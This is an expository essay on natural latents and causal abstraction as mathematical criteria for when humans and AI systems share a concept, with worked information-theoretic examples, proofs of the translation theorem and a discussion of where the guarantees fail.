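# Natural Latents and Causal Abstraction as Grounds for Concepts Shared by Humans and AI

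## What natural latents and causal abstraction each try to establish

Natural latents and causal abstraction are two mathematical theories about high-level concepts. Both try to specify what it takes for a concept such as temperature to capture something real about a system made of many small parts. Researchers use both to work out whether a person and an AI system share a concept. Suppose a physicist and a neural network (layers of simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training) both accurately predict the pressure in a sealed container of gas. The physicist uses the temperature to make the prediction. Does the network also have the concept of temperature?

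"Yes" could mean that any good predictor of this gas would have the concept, so the network has it simply because it predicts well. Natural latents bear on this claim. "Yes" could also mean that a simple model with temperature in it correctly describes the steps by which this particular network computes its output from its input, which is the kind of claim causal abstraction bears on.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. If the network receives every particle's velocity as input, anyone could use its first layer to compute the average kinetic energy, and from that the temperature, even if the later layers never use the average. For the opposite case, a commenter on *What is Abstraction?* (2019), a blog post by the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth, made up a property of DNA. A strand is "ana" if a certain scrambling function turns its sequence into a prime number.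 A network that learned to detect ana strands might use that property in its computation, and a causal model containing "ana" would then describe the network correctly. But the concept would not help biologists predict anything else about the organism.

### Models, latents and bits

An agent's generative model is a probability distribution over the things it observes and the things it posits to explain them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) write X1, X2 and so on for the observables, which are the parts of the world the agent makes predictions about. They write Λ for a latent variable, or latent, which the agent does not observe directly. In their simplest example, the observables are rolls of a die and the latent is the die's unknown bias.

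Most everyday concepts are latents in this sense, including ones that seem directly visible. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* gives the example of a ball. Nobody observes balls in general, and even a single ball reaches the mind as patches of colour and sensations of touch, from which the brain infers an object. The essay assumes only that a probabilistic model approximates the behaviour of a brain or network well, not that either one stores probability tables. This is still a substantial assumption, and the mathematics starts from it.

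The entropy of a variable Y, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. It is one bit for a fair coin flip, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and zero for a coin with two heads. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. X determines Y when H(Y|X) is zero and nearly determines Y when it is small, so researchers can measure how close one agent's concept is to being a function of another's.

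A natural latent is a latent variable that mediates between a set of observables and is redundant across them. It mediates if the observables are independent of one another once its value is known. It is redundant if each observable alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium, where the observables are the detailed states of well-separated chunks of the gas. Every chunk has the same temperature, so any one of them is enough to work it out. Once the temperature is known, the particles in one chunk give no further information about the particles in another.

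### Same predictions, different insides

Checking that the physicist and the network make the same predictions is not enough, because models can agree on every testable prediction and still differ internally. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous. He illustrated it with a field linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Nothing in the speakers' behaviour settles whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

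A toy version of the gas shows the same thing with numbers. Let there be two chunks, each with two features. One feature is whether the gas is hot or cold, which is always the same for both chunks. The other is a local detail, say whether some marked particle is moving left or right, which is a separate coin flip in each chunk. That makes eight equally likely combinations. Three agents might explain them as follows:

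- Alice's latent is "hot or cold". Given its value, each chunk flips a coin for its own detail.
- Bob's latent is the complete state of the first chunk. The second chunk copies hot or cold from it and flips a coin for its detail.
- Carol's latent is the complete state of the second chunk, and the first chunk does the copying.

All three agents assign a probability of one eighth to every combination, so they agree on observables, and no observation of the chunks could favour one agent over another. Yet their latents differ, because knowing the value of Bob's latent leaves one bit of uncertainty about Carol's, and vice versa.

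But hot-or-cold can be recovered from either Bob's latent or Carol's by ignoring the local detail. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem guarantees that a natural latent can be recovered from any other latent that mediates between the same observables.

Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence suggests that minds usually do share concepts. They observe, for example, that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If each example answers one yes-or-no question ("is this a dog?"), five examples supply at most five bits, enough to single out one candidate meaning among 32. There are far more ways than that to sort the world's objects into dogs and non-dogs, so the child must have ruled out most of them before hearing the word. They add that researchers find human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, and that parts of separately trained networks can often be merged.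 But they found that scientists lacked a condition they could check to rule out the Quinean case for a given concept.

The guarantee is separate from the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader conjecture often presented with it. In slides hosted by the Topos Institute, Wentworth states the hypothesis as the claim that most human concepts summarise the information about a part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same concepts. This is an empirical claim about brains and machines, and it could be false even though the theorem is true. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* also points out a practical problem with applying the theorem to language models. Latents are relative to an environment, and these models have mostly observed human text, whereas people observe the physical world. The theorem applies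 to the physicist and the network only if both are predicting the same things.

### Causal models and interventions

The discussion so far has involved only probabilities, but causal abstraction requires causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the others. For example, a heater's setting may determine the temperature of a gas, which determines the reading on a pressure gauge. An intervention overrides one variable's rule and holds that variable at a chosen value.

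Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Someone who sees a high reading on the gauge should conclude that the gas is hot, but forcing the needle up by hand neither warms the gas nor reveals anything about it. Probabilities over the observables do not by themselves distinguish these cases, because the heater, the gas and the needle go up and down together whichever of them is the cause.

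In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers in an obvious sense already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, since they can list its weights and compute its activations. Yet nobody can read an explanation off that list. People can easily write a simple algorithm that does the same task using concepts they understand, but it may have no connection to the network's internals. Geiger and colleagues want a criterion for when such an algorithm is a faithful account of the network.

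The criterion compares two ways of getting a high-level result. The first is to intervene on the detailed model, let it run, and translate the result into high-level terms. The second is to translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the simple model. If the two results always agree, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. The translation is a function called the alignment map (unrelated to "AI alignment"), which someone has to supply.

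Translation of this kind discards detail, so one high-level intervention can correspond to many low-level ones. There are countless ways to set the particles' speeds so that the gas has a temperature of 350 kelvin. One gives the particles an ordinary spread of speeds, while another freezes half the container and heats the other half enough to produce the same average energy. According to the explainer *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a high-level variable is a good choice if its effects are consistent across all the ways of realising it. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, note that most existing definitions assume this consistency and are not well defined without it, and they propose a more general definition for cases where it fails. For temperature, it seems that one must either accept a generalisation of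 this kind or exclude the half-frozen container from the set of interventions.

### The two theories side by side

| | Natural latents | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Shared predictions: two agents assign the same probabilities to the chosen observables | Two fixed causal models, with an alignment map from the detailed one to the simple one |
| What a proof delivers | A translation exists: the other agent's latent determines this one | The given map commutes with interventions: the order of intervening and translating makes no difference |
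| What the claim ranges over | All rival models whose latents mediate between the observables | All interventions in a chosen set |
| In the gas example | Temperature is computable from whatever mediating latent the network uses | Changing the part of the network matched to temperature changes its output as the simple model predicts |

The word "all" covers different things in the two columns. For natural latents, it covers other minds, including ones that nobody has built or examined. The physicist can in principle check the two conditions on her own latent without examining the network's internals, though she has to assume that the network's model contains a latent that mediates. For causal abstraction, "all" covers things one might do to a single system, and someone has to examine that system's internals. Networks suit this unusually well because the experimenter can measure and set every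 small variable exactly. That isn't possible in the other systems to which Geiger and colleagues mention researchers have applied causal abstraction, such as weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics.

### Where the theories came from

Causal abstraction in its present form goes back to 2017, when Rubenstein and colleagues defined an "exact transformation" between causal models. Their definition uses one map for the values of variables and another for interventions. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018, published in 2019), Beckers and Halpern found this too permissive, because someone free to choose both maps and the probability distribution can make quite different models look equivalent. They proposed a sequence of stricter definitions, in which the map between values comes to determine which high-level intervention matches which low-level one. Other definitions followed,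 and Zennaro (2022) reviewed the competing versions in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* to help users choose one for their application.

Natural latents came out of the same line of thought. In *What is Abstraction?* Wentworth wrote that he was interested "primarily in abstraction of causal dags", meaning causal models drawn as arrows without loops. The next five posts in his collection *Abstraction 2020* all have causality in their titles. When a reader of *Examples of Causal Abstraction* (2019) pointed him to Beckers and Halpern, he replied that he was working on essentially the same problem.

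He moved on for several reasons, some better than others. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, his review of Beckers and Halpern, he objected to their conjecture that, technicalities aside, their strong kind of abstraction always sorts the low-level variables into fixed, non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable. His counterexample was a fluid made of colliding particles. Particles move in and out of any given patch of fluid, so no fixed grouping would work. He later conceded that the example fails because the fluid model does not satisfy their definition of abstraction. He took this as a sign that the definition covered less than he had thought, and offered a different counterexample in which the low-level model shuffles variables at random.

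A second complaint, which has held up better, is that requiring a summary to stay accurate under every possible intervention is often too much to ask. We don't expect fluid dynamics to stay accurate after someone pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner of it. Wentworth had drafted several accounts of abstraction as a transformation of causal models, and he came to think that its defining feature was throwing away information.

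*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) shifts the focus from causal influence to information. On this view, a good summary keeps only the information that is relevant far away. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, for example, the exact voltages on the chip affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. Wentworth kept causal influence as a second kind of relevance, which matters for planning, while probabilistic information matters for prediction.

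His wider aim probably led him in the same direction. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from 2022, he describes wanting to recover, from the low-level dynamics of a bacterium, a financial market or a neural network, something that counts as its model of the world. He also says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world rather than the internal organisation of whatever is modelling it. A test that takes one detailed model and one proposed simplification as given does little to help with that project.

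The remaining step was redundancy. A gear's rotation speed shows up in every patch of its metal, so you can learn it from any patch and use it to predict the others. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* presents this redundancy as the mark of a good abstraction and argues that it is equivalent to the earlier idea of information at a distance. By the time of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, the conditions for a natural latent were mediation and redundancy. Both were statements about probabilities, and the theorem's premises did not involve interventions.

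## Testing whether any other agent's model must contain a concept

Mediation and redundancy each have an error measured in bits, and Alice can calculate both errors from her own model. Wentworth and Lorell prove what she can then conclude about the models of agents she has never examined. For two observables the test goes as follows:

1. Choose two parts of the world, X1 and X2, to which both agents assign the same joint probabilities. The agents can disagree about everything else, but they need to agree on where X1 ends and X2 begins.
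2. Propose a latent, A, in Alice's model.
3. Calculate its mediation error, I(X1;X2|A). This is the number of bits by which learning X1 reduces the uncertainty about X2, on average, for someone who already knows A.
4. Calculate its two redundancy errors, H(A|X1) and H(A|X2). Each is the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing one observable.
5. Read off the guarantee. If another agent, Bob, explains the same observables with a latent B whose own mediation error is ε, then H(A|B) ≤ ε + H(A|X1) + H(A|X2).

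The ε in the last step is the mediation error of Bob's latent. Alice's mediation error does not appear in the bound, but it matters for whether her latent captures everything the two observables have in common.

The toy gas, whose two chunks share hot or cold but not their local details, makes a convenient first case. Here are four latents Alice might propose, with all errors in bits:

| Proposed latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, chunk 1 | Redundancy error, chunk 2 | Bound on H(A\|B) if B mediates exactly |
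|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot or cold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete state of chunk 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete state of both chunks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only hot-or-cold has no errors, so it is the only natural latent of the four. The bounds for the others cannot be tightened. If Bob's latent is hot-or-cold, he lacks one bit of the state of chunk 1 and two bits of the state of both chunks. The constant's guarantee is perfect but trivial, because any agent can work out the value of a constant.

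### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The guarantee rests on a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call "mediator determines redund", where a "redund" is any variable that satisfies redundancy. Let M be a latent that mediates between X1 and X2, and let R be a redund. In the exact case, R can be computed from either observable, so R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. By the theorem, M determines R.

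Given any value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so anything computed from X1 alone is independent of anything computed from X2 alone. In particular, f1(X1) is independent of f2(X2). Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given that value of M.

A variable can be independent of itself only if there is no uncertainty about it. Let p be the probability that R equals r, given the value of M. Since f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent given M, the probability that both equal r is p². They are always equal, so that probability is also p. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. This holds for every possible r, so R has exactly one possible value once M is known.

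*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between the two observables. Information can only get from one to the other through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

Real concepts rarely satisfy either condition exactly, and the argument survives small errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof, and an argument in that style has two steps. The first splits the uncertainty about R given M into a part that X1 would resolve and a part that it would not:

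H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|M,X1)

The last term is at most H(R|X1), since knowing M as well can only help. The second step bounds the other term:

I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X2)

To see why, suppose for a moment that X2 determined R. Then R could not reveal more about X1 than X2 itself does, which is I(X1;X2|M). If X2 leaves some uncertainty about R, that uncertainty, H(R|X2), is the most that R can add. Putting the steps together gives

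H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

If neither redundancy error exceeds ε_red, the bound is the mediation error plus 2ε_red, as Wentworth and Lorell state it.

Their own proof starts with a diagram in which arrows run from M to X1 and from M to X2. The error of this diagram is the mediation error. They then attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2. By their Dangly Bit Lemma, attaching a variable this way increases the error by at most the uncertainty that remains about it given the variable it is attached to. The two copies therefore add at most H(R|X1) and H(R|X2). Removing X1 and X2 leaves two copies of R attached to M, and the error of that diagram is H(R|M).

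R comes from Alice's model and M from Bob's, so it isn't obvious whose probabilities H(R|M) refers to. This matters little because the right-hand side of the bound depends only on how each agent's latent relates to the observables. The inequality therefore holds for any joint distribution that preserves both relationships. Agreement on observables ensures that such a distribution exists, but approximate agreement is not always enough. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that the proof also works without a single distribution over both agents' latents, if particular values replace the random variables and the length of the shortest program that outputs a value replaces its entropy.

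### The translation theorem

Alice can now put her latent in the role of R and Bob's in the role of M. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it as long as his mediates. She doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's latent, which could have a thousand components or correspond to nothing she has a word for.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, so the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. When Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both of their latents mediate, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

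The converse is easy to prove because Bob can choose a trivial latent, such as X1 itself. X1 is a mediator because X1 and X2 are independent given X1. If Alice's guarantee covers every mediator, her latent must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could equally have chosen X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2. Her latent is then a function of each observable separately, which is exactly the redundancy condition.

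In the toy gas, Bob and Carol made these two choices. The argument also works when redundancy holds only approximately. To guarantee that every exact mediator leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about her latent, Alice must keep both of her redundancy errors at or below δ. But errors of δ guarantee only that at most 2δ bits remain, so the necessary and sufficient conditions differ by a factor of two.

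The converse is false without the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. A constant is a function of every latent Bob could have, yet it doesn't explain why the two chunks are both hot or both cold. A less trivial example is whether a gas is above 50°C. Alice could work this out from any large enough chunk, so every mediator determines it. But it doesn't mediate, since chunks at 60°C and 90°C are both above 50°C and lead to very different predictions about the rest of the container. Redundancy is enough to make a concept recoverable from other agents' models, and requiring mediation as well excludes concepts that are recoverable because they leave out most of the shared information.

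Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's latents account for everything that connects them, then a natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. Scientists could do this check before anyone has thought of the new theory. This seems right, but it applies only to observables that the old theory predicted correctly.

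### "A function of yours" and "the same as yours"

The theorem guarantees only that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. His may contain much more than hers, just as the complete state of a chunk contains more than whether it is hot or cold. So if the physicist's temperature passes the test and the network's latent mediates, the network's latent must contain the temperature, but the network need not have a latent that is just the temperature.

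For the two latents to be equivalent, both must be natural. Each is then a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies in both directions and each latent determines the other. They can differ only in how they label their values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Bob's latent given Alice's is at most her mediation error plus his two redundancy errors.

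The same theorem shows that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redund. It is the smallest mediator because every other mediator determines it and so contains at least as much information. It is the largest redund because it is a mediator and so determines every other redund. In the gas example, anything Alice could work out from either chunk alone, such as whether the gas is above 50°C, is a function of the temperature.

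Wentworth and Lorell use these properties to suggest why real systems might converge on natural latents. A system that must predict some observables from others, but can pass only limited information between them, has a reason to keep the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction. A system that must keep working when some inputs fail has a reason to track information it could recover from any of its inputs. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is a theorem. A system with enough memory could store the complete state of the first chunk and predict just as well.

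### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Someone has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. They flip it 1,000 times, record the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeat this with another 1,000 flips. The observables are the two batches. The mediator M is the coin's bias, and the redund R is the majority result from the first batch.

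The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own majority, so the redundancy error for that batch is also zero. The only error comes from inferring the first batch's majority from the second. Wentworth and Lorell calculate it by summing over the possible numbers of heads in the two batches, and get 0.058 bits.

A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. The proportion of heads in 1,000 flips typically falls within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, of the bias, so the two majorities are likely to differ only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range has a prior probability of about 6%, and inside it the majority is close to a fair coin flip, which has one bit of entropy. The average over all biases is therefore about 0.06 bits.

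If both redundancy errors are set to 0.058, the theorem gives an upper bound on H(R|M) of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But one of the errors is zero, and tracking them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, roughly the uncertainty in a coin that lands heads 993 times in 1,000. Under the usual bell-curve approximation to the number of heads, the true value of H(R|M) is about 0.041 bits, only about 0.017 bits below the tighter bound.

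The majority is nonetheless a poor candidate for a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. First batches with 510 and 900 heads have the same majority but lead to very different predictions about the second batch. The bias does mediate, but it is a real number, and no finite batch of flips could determine its exact value.

One compromise is to round the bias. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". If the coin's bias is rounded to the nearest tenth, each batch leaves about a third of a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value, which has an entropy of about 3.4 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from biases near a rounding boundary such as 0.45. There is also a small mediation error, because batches with 580 and 620 heads both suggest a rounded bias of 0.6 but lead to slightly different predictions.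 Finer rounding reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy errors.

### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. For an exact natural latent, redundancy requires functions f1 and f2 such that f1(X1) always equals f2(X2), which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent given the value of that constraint. An exact natural latent exists if and only if there is a constraint that meets both requirements, and the latent is then the constraint's value.

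This is easy to see in a table of joint probabilities. For the toy gas, with "left" and "right" as the local detail, the table is:

| | Chunk 2: hot, left | Chunk 2: hot, right | Chunk 2: cold, left | Chunk 2: cold, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chunk 1: hot, left** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chunk 1: hot, right** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chunk 1: cold, left** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **Chunk 1: cold, right** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

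The nonzero entries form two blocks, and the chunks are independent within each block. Either chunk alone determines which block the gas is in. The block's label, hot or cold, is the natural latent.

The zeros in the table are essential. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. All four combinations have nonzero probability, so the table is a single block, and any function of X1 that always equals a function of X2 must be constant. But a constant doesn't mediate, because it accounts for none of the roughly 0.53 bits of information that X1 and X2 share. Using X1 as the latent removes the mediation error but leaves 0.47 bits of redundancy error with respect to X2, so neither candidate comes close to passing.

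*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* describes the general case in terms of entropy. Every mediator determines every redund, so the largest redund never has more entropy than the smallest mediator. If their entropies are equal, they are the same variable up to relabelling, and that variable is a natural latent. If their entropies differ, any latent with an entropy between the two must trade mediation error against redundancy error. For the unreliable copy, the largest redund has zero entropy, while any exact mediator has at least the 0.53 bits that the flips share.

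Real examples usually satisfy the condition only approximately, and an equilibrium gas in a fixed container comes very close. A cubic micrometre of ordinary air contains about 25 million molecules, enough to estimate the temperature from their speeds to within about 0.05 kelvin. Estimates from two such chunks will almost never differ noticeably, so their agreement is very nearly a deterministic constraint. Chaotic motion scrambles the other details as they spread from one chunk towards the other, so well-separated chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

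The choice of chunks matters for both conditions. A chunk containing ten molecules would give a poor estimate of the temperature. If the chunks touch, a molecule leaving one is about to enter the other, and the temperature carries no information about that molecule. The natural latent also depends on what is uncertain to begin with. If someone might have pumped gas into the container, the density of one chunk helps predict the density of another, so temperature alone no longer mediates between the chunks, but temperature and density together would.

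The observables can also be the same system at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a process in which one part of the state almost never changes and the rest becomes thoroughly scrambled. A fly in one of two sealed rooms, for instance, will still be in the same room an hour from now, but its present position within the room won't help predict where in the room it will be. The room is therefore a natural latent between the fly's position now and its position in an hour.

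### Looking for natural latents in data

Natural latents are easier to find under a different definition of redundancy, which requires that once either observable is known, the other adds nothing about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies this condition and mediation a stochastic natural latent. The kind discussed so far, in which each observable must determine the latent, is a deterministic natural latent. A researcher can look for stochastic natural latents by searching a dataset for three variables where any two are independent given the third.

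A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone there gets goose pimples. Suppose both happen at exactly the same temperatures. Someone who has seen the mirror then learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin, although they still don't know the exact temperature. So the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

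In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent can exist only if the probability table has the block structure, and then the block label is a deterministic natural latent. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that something similar holds when there are errors, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it.

Lorell published a new proof a year later, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026), after about a month of work with language models. The proof is code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and Lorell judged it too ugly to write out in prose. The result covers any two observables with finitely many values. For any latent, some function of the observables has deterministic errors whose sum is at most C times the sum of the latent's three stochastic errors, where C is the same for every distribution. A commenter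 who had formalised the conjecture independently confirmed that the code proves his version too.

The theorem is reassuring in principle, but its guarantee is still weak in practice. Lorell's proof gives C = 1,771, and commenters later reduced it to 96. Even at 96, the stochastic errors must add up to no more than about 0.001 bits to guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits. A constant latent always has a total error equal to the information the observables share, so the theorem is informative only when its bound is lower than that. Lorell thinks the true value of C is probably between 2 and 5, which would make the result much more useful. He still wants a constructive proof that would show how to find the deterministic latent.

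### Grouping observables

The coin example treats 1,000 flips as one observable, and the bound would be much worse if each flip counted separately. Two single flips of the unknown coin match two times in three. Alice's best option is then something like using the first flip as her latent, which has a redundancy error of 0.92 bits, out of a possible one, with respect to the second. With batches, the error in predicting one batch's majority from the other's is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. It is roughly 0.18 bits for batches of 100, 0.058 for batches of 1,000 and 0.006 for batches of 100,000.

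Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a die, where a single roll gives very little information about the die's bias. They first use a weaker kind of redundancy, in which any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. This condition holds, but the error in the resulting guarantee grows with the number of observables. The proof of the corresponding older theorem in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows why, since it bounds a contribution from each observable and adds them up. If each of 1,000 rolls contributes 0.01 bits, the total is 10 bits, which is more information than a sensibly rounded bias contains.

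They fix this by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the remaining 500 as the other. Each half gives a good estimate of the bias, and the bound has only three terms. Grouping also extends the guarantee to latents that account for the dependence between the halves but not for patterns within them. Every latent covered before is still covered, because a latent that makes all 1,000 rolls independent of one another also makes the two halves independent.

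A drawback is that a concept relevant to only one group drops out. Suppose someone uses a loaded die for the first 250 of 500 rolls and a fair one for the rest. The first die's bias connects the first 250 rolls to one another, but the other 250 carry no information about it. The bias is not redundant across the two halves, so Alice has no guarantee that Bob's latent contains it. She could get that guarantee by testing the first 125 rolls against the next 125, because the bias is an approximate natural latent over those two groups.

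## Conditions under which the guarantee of a shared concept fails

Alice starts the test by choosing two parts of the world as observables, and the result depends on her choice. Three ways of dividing up the toy gas, with its hot or cold chunks and their marked particles, give three different natural latents:

| First observable | Second observable | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Hot or cold |
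| Chunk 1 now | Chunk 1 an instant later | Complete state of chunk 1 |
| Temperatures of both chunks | Particle directions in both chunks | A constant |

In the second row, nothing has had time to change, so the complete state of chunk 1 passes perfectly. The same latent had a redundancy error of one bit when the observables were the two chunks. In the third row, the observables are independent, so they share no information for a concept to summarise.

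A concept is therefore natural only relative to a division of the world. Causal abstraction leaves a similar freedom in the choice of interventions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree or converge on a way to divide the observables. They usually picture observables that are separate in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it. If Bob instead divides the gas by feature, as in the third row, a constant mediates between his observables, and nobody can recover hot-or-cold from a constant.

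The freedom to choose observables also makes natural latents very common. One critic objected that agents end up with a "fractal of latents", most of which are irrelevant to anyone trying to communicate with an AI or interpret it. Wentworth replied that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. A cat's genome is natural over the cells of that cat, whereas the features that cats share are natural over cats across the Earth. A latent that covers more of space and time is more likely to matter to any given agent. More specific information can override this, such as knowing that the agent will often meet a particular cat.

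The critic still objected that the features cats share worldwide may not be the ones that matter most about cats, and that a mouse mainly needs to avoid the nearest cat every time. Wentworth's reply seems reasonable as a rule of thumb for which concepts two strangers should try first. But it isn't part of the theorem, and it leaves out what the agents want, which surely affects the categories they find useful. A concept can pass the test even if the other agent has no word for it and no reason to think about it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

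### When predictions only nearly agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, which real agents never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by counterexample that agents with nearly the same predictions need not have nearly the same natural latents.

The counterexample measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

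D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of bits of evidence for P over Q that an observation provides when P is correct. Wentworth and Lorell use it throughout their theory, including as the measure of mediation error.

Suppose a channel carries a random message one million bits long, with input X1 and output X2. X2 is a copy of X1 if the channel works, and random and unrelated to X1 if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

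Alice and Bob disagree by about 50 bits whether or not the channel works. If it works, the output matches the input, and Alice gave that pair of strings about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob did; if it is broken, Bob's probability is higher by the same factor. Fifty bits looks small compared with the two million bits the agents are trying to predict.

Alice's natural latent is the message, X1. It mediates exactly, and X1 determines it. X2 also determines it unless the channel is broken, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and would leave a million bits of uncertainty, so the redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is a constant, which has no redundancy error and a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are natural to an extremely good approximation, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

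If Alice overlooked the agreement condition and put these errors into the bound, she would conclude that Bob's latent leaves at most two billionths of a bit of uncertainty about hers, when it actually leaves a million bits. The calculation goes wrong because the redundancy error comes from Alice's probabilities and the mediation error comes from Bob's. Under Bob's probabilities, X2 reveals almost nothing about X1, so the redundancy error of Alice's latent is about a million bits.

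The example can be made as extreme as one likes. With a message of 2⁵⁰ bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the disagreement only doubles, to 100 bits. The errors in the two latents fall below 10⁻¹⁵ bits, and the latents differ by about 10¹⁵ bits.

A reader of the 2025 paper pointed out that a theorem for approximate agreement would be useful because it would show that if an AI were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, its model would have to contain approximate versions of their concepts for that part. Wentworth replied that the theorems aren't always robust to this kind of approximation. He expected the same problem when two agents start out in agreement and one then learns more.

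The counterexample is less alarming than it looks in one respect, because Alice and Bob don't agree in any ordinary sense. If asked whether the output would match the input, Alice would say yes and Bob no, both with near certainty. Using the channel once would also settle the matter. Each matching bit doubles the odds that the channel works, so Bob would be at even odds after 50 matching bits and as confident as Alice after 100. Commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that two realistic training sets would differ in this way. One also asked whether robustness is desirable, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists think about the whole brain.

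In a milder case, Alice thinks the channel has a one in a thousand chance of working and Bob thinks it has a one in a million chance. The KL divergence is then below 0.01 bits in both directions, and ordinary comparisons of their predictions would reveal little difference. Yet a constant latent has a mediation error of about one bit for Bob and about 1,000 bits for Alice. Rare events can matter this much whenever a lot of shared information depends on them, so Alice should check both that the average disagreement is small and that Bob agrees about the particular events that make her latent informative.

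### Two ways round the problem

One way to avoid this problem is to do without probabilities over the observables. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proposed a version of the theorem for Solomonoff inductors, idealised agents that look for the shortest programs that reproduce their data. In this version, the observables are particular strings of data, and the length of the shortest program that outputs a string replaces entropy.

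The two conditions carry over to strings. A string L mediates between the data strings if L plus a separate remainder for each data string is about as short as the shortest joint description of them all. L is redundant if, for each data string, L plus a remainder is about as short as the shortest description of that string. A short program can then compute any redundant string from any mediating string. The program's length is at most of the order of the two approximation errors plus the logarithm of the length of the shortest description of the data.

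In the channel example, Alice and Bob would both see the same two strings. If the strings match, the natural latent is the message for both of them, and if the strings are unrelated, the latent is empty for both. Their earlier opinions about the channel make no difference.

No program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string, so nobody can run this version's test exactly. The theorem assumes that both agents write their descriptions in the same programming language and use only background knowledge that they expect the other to have. A person and an AI with very different background knowledge might therefore still disagree.

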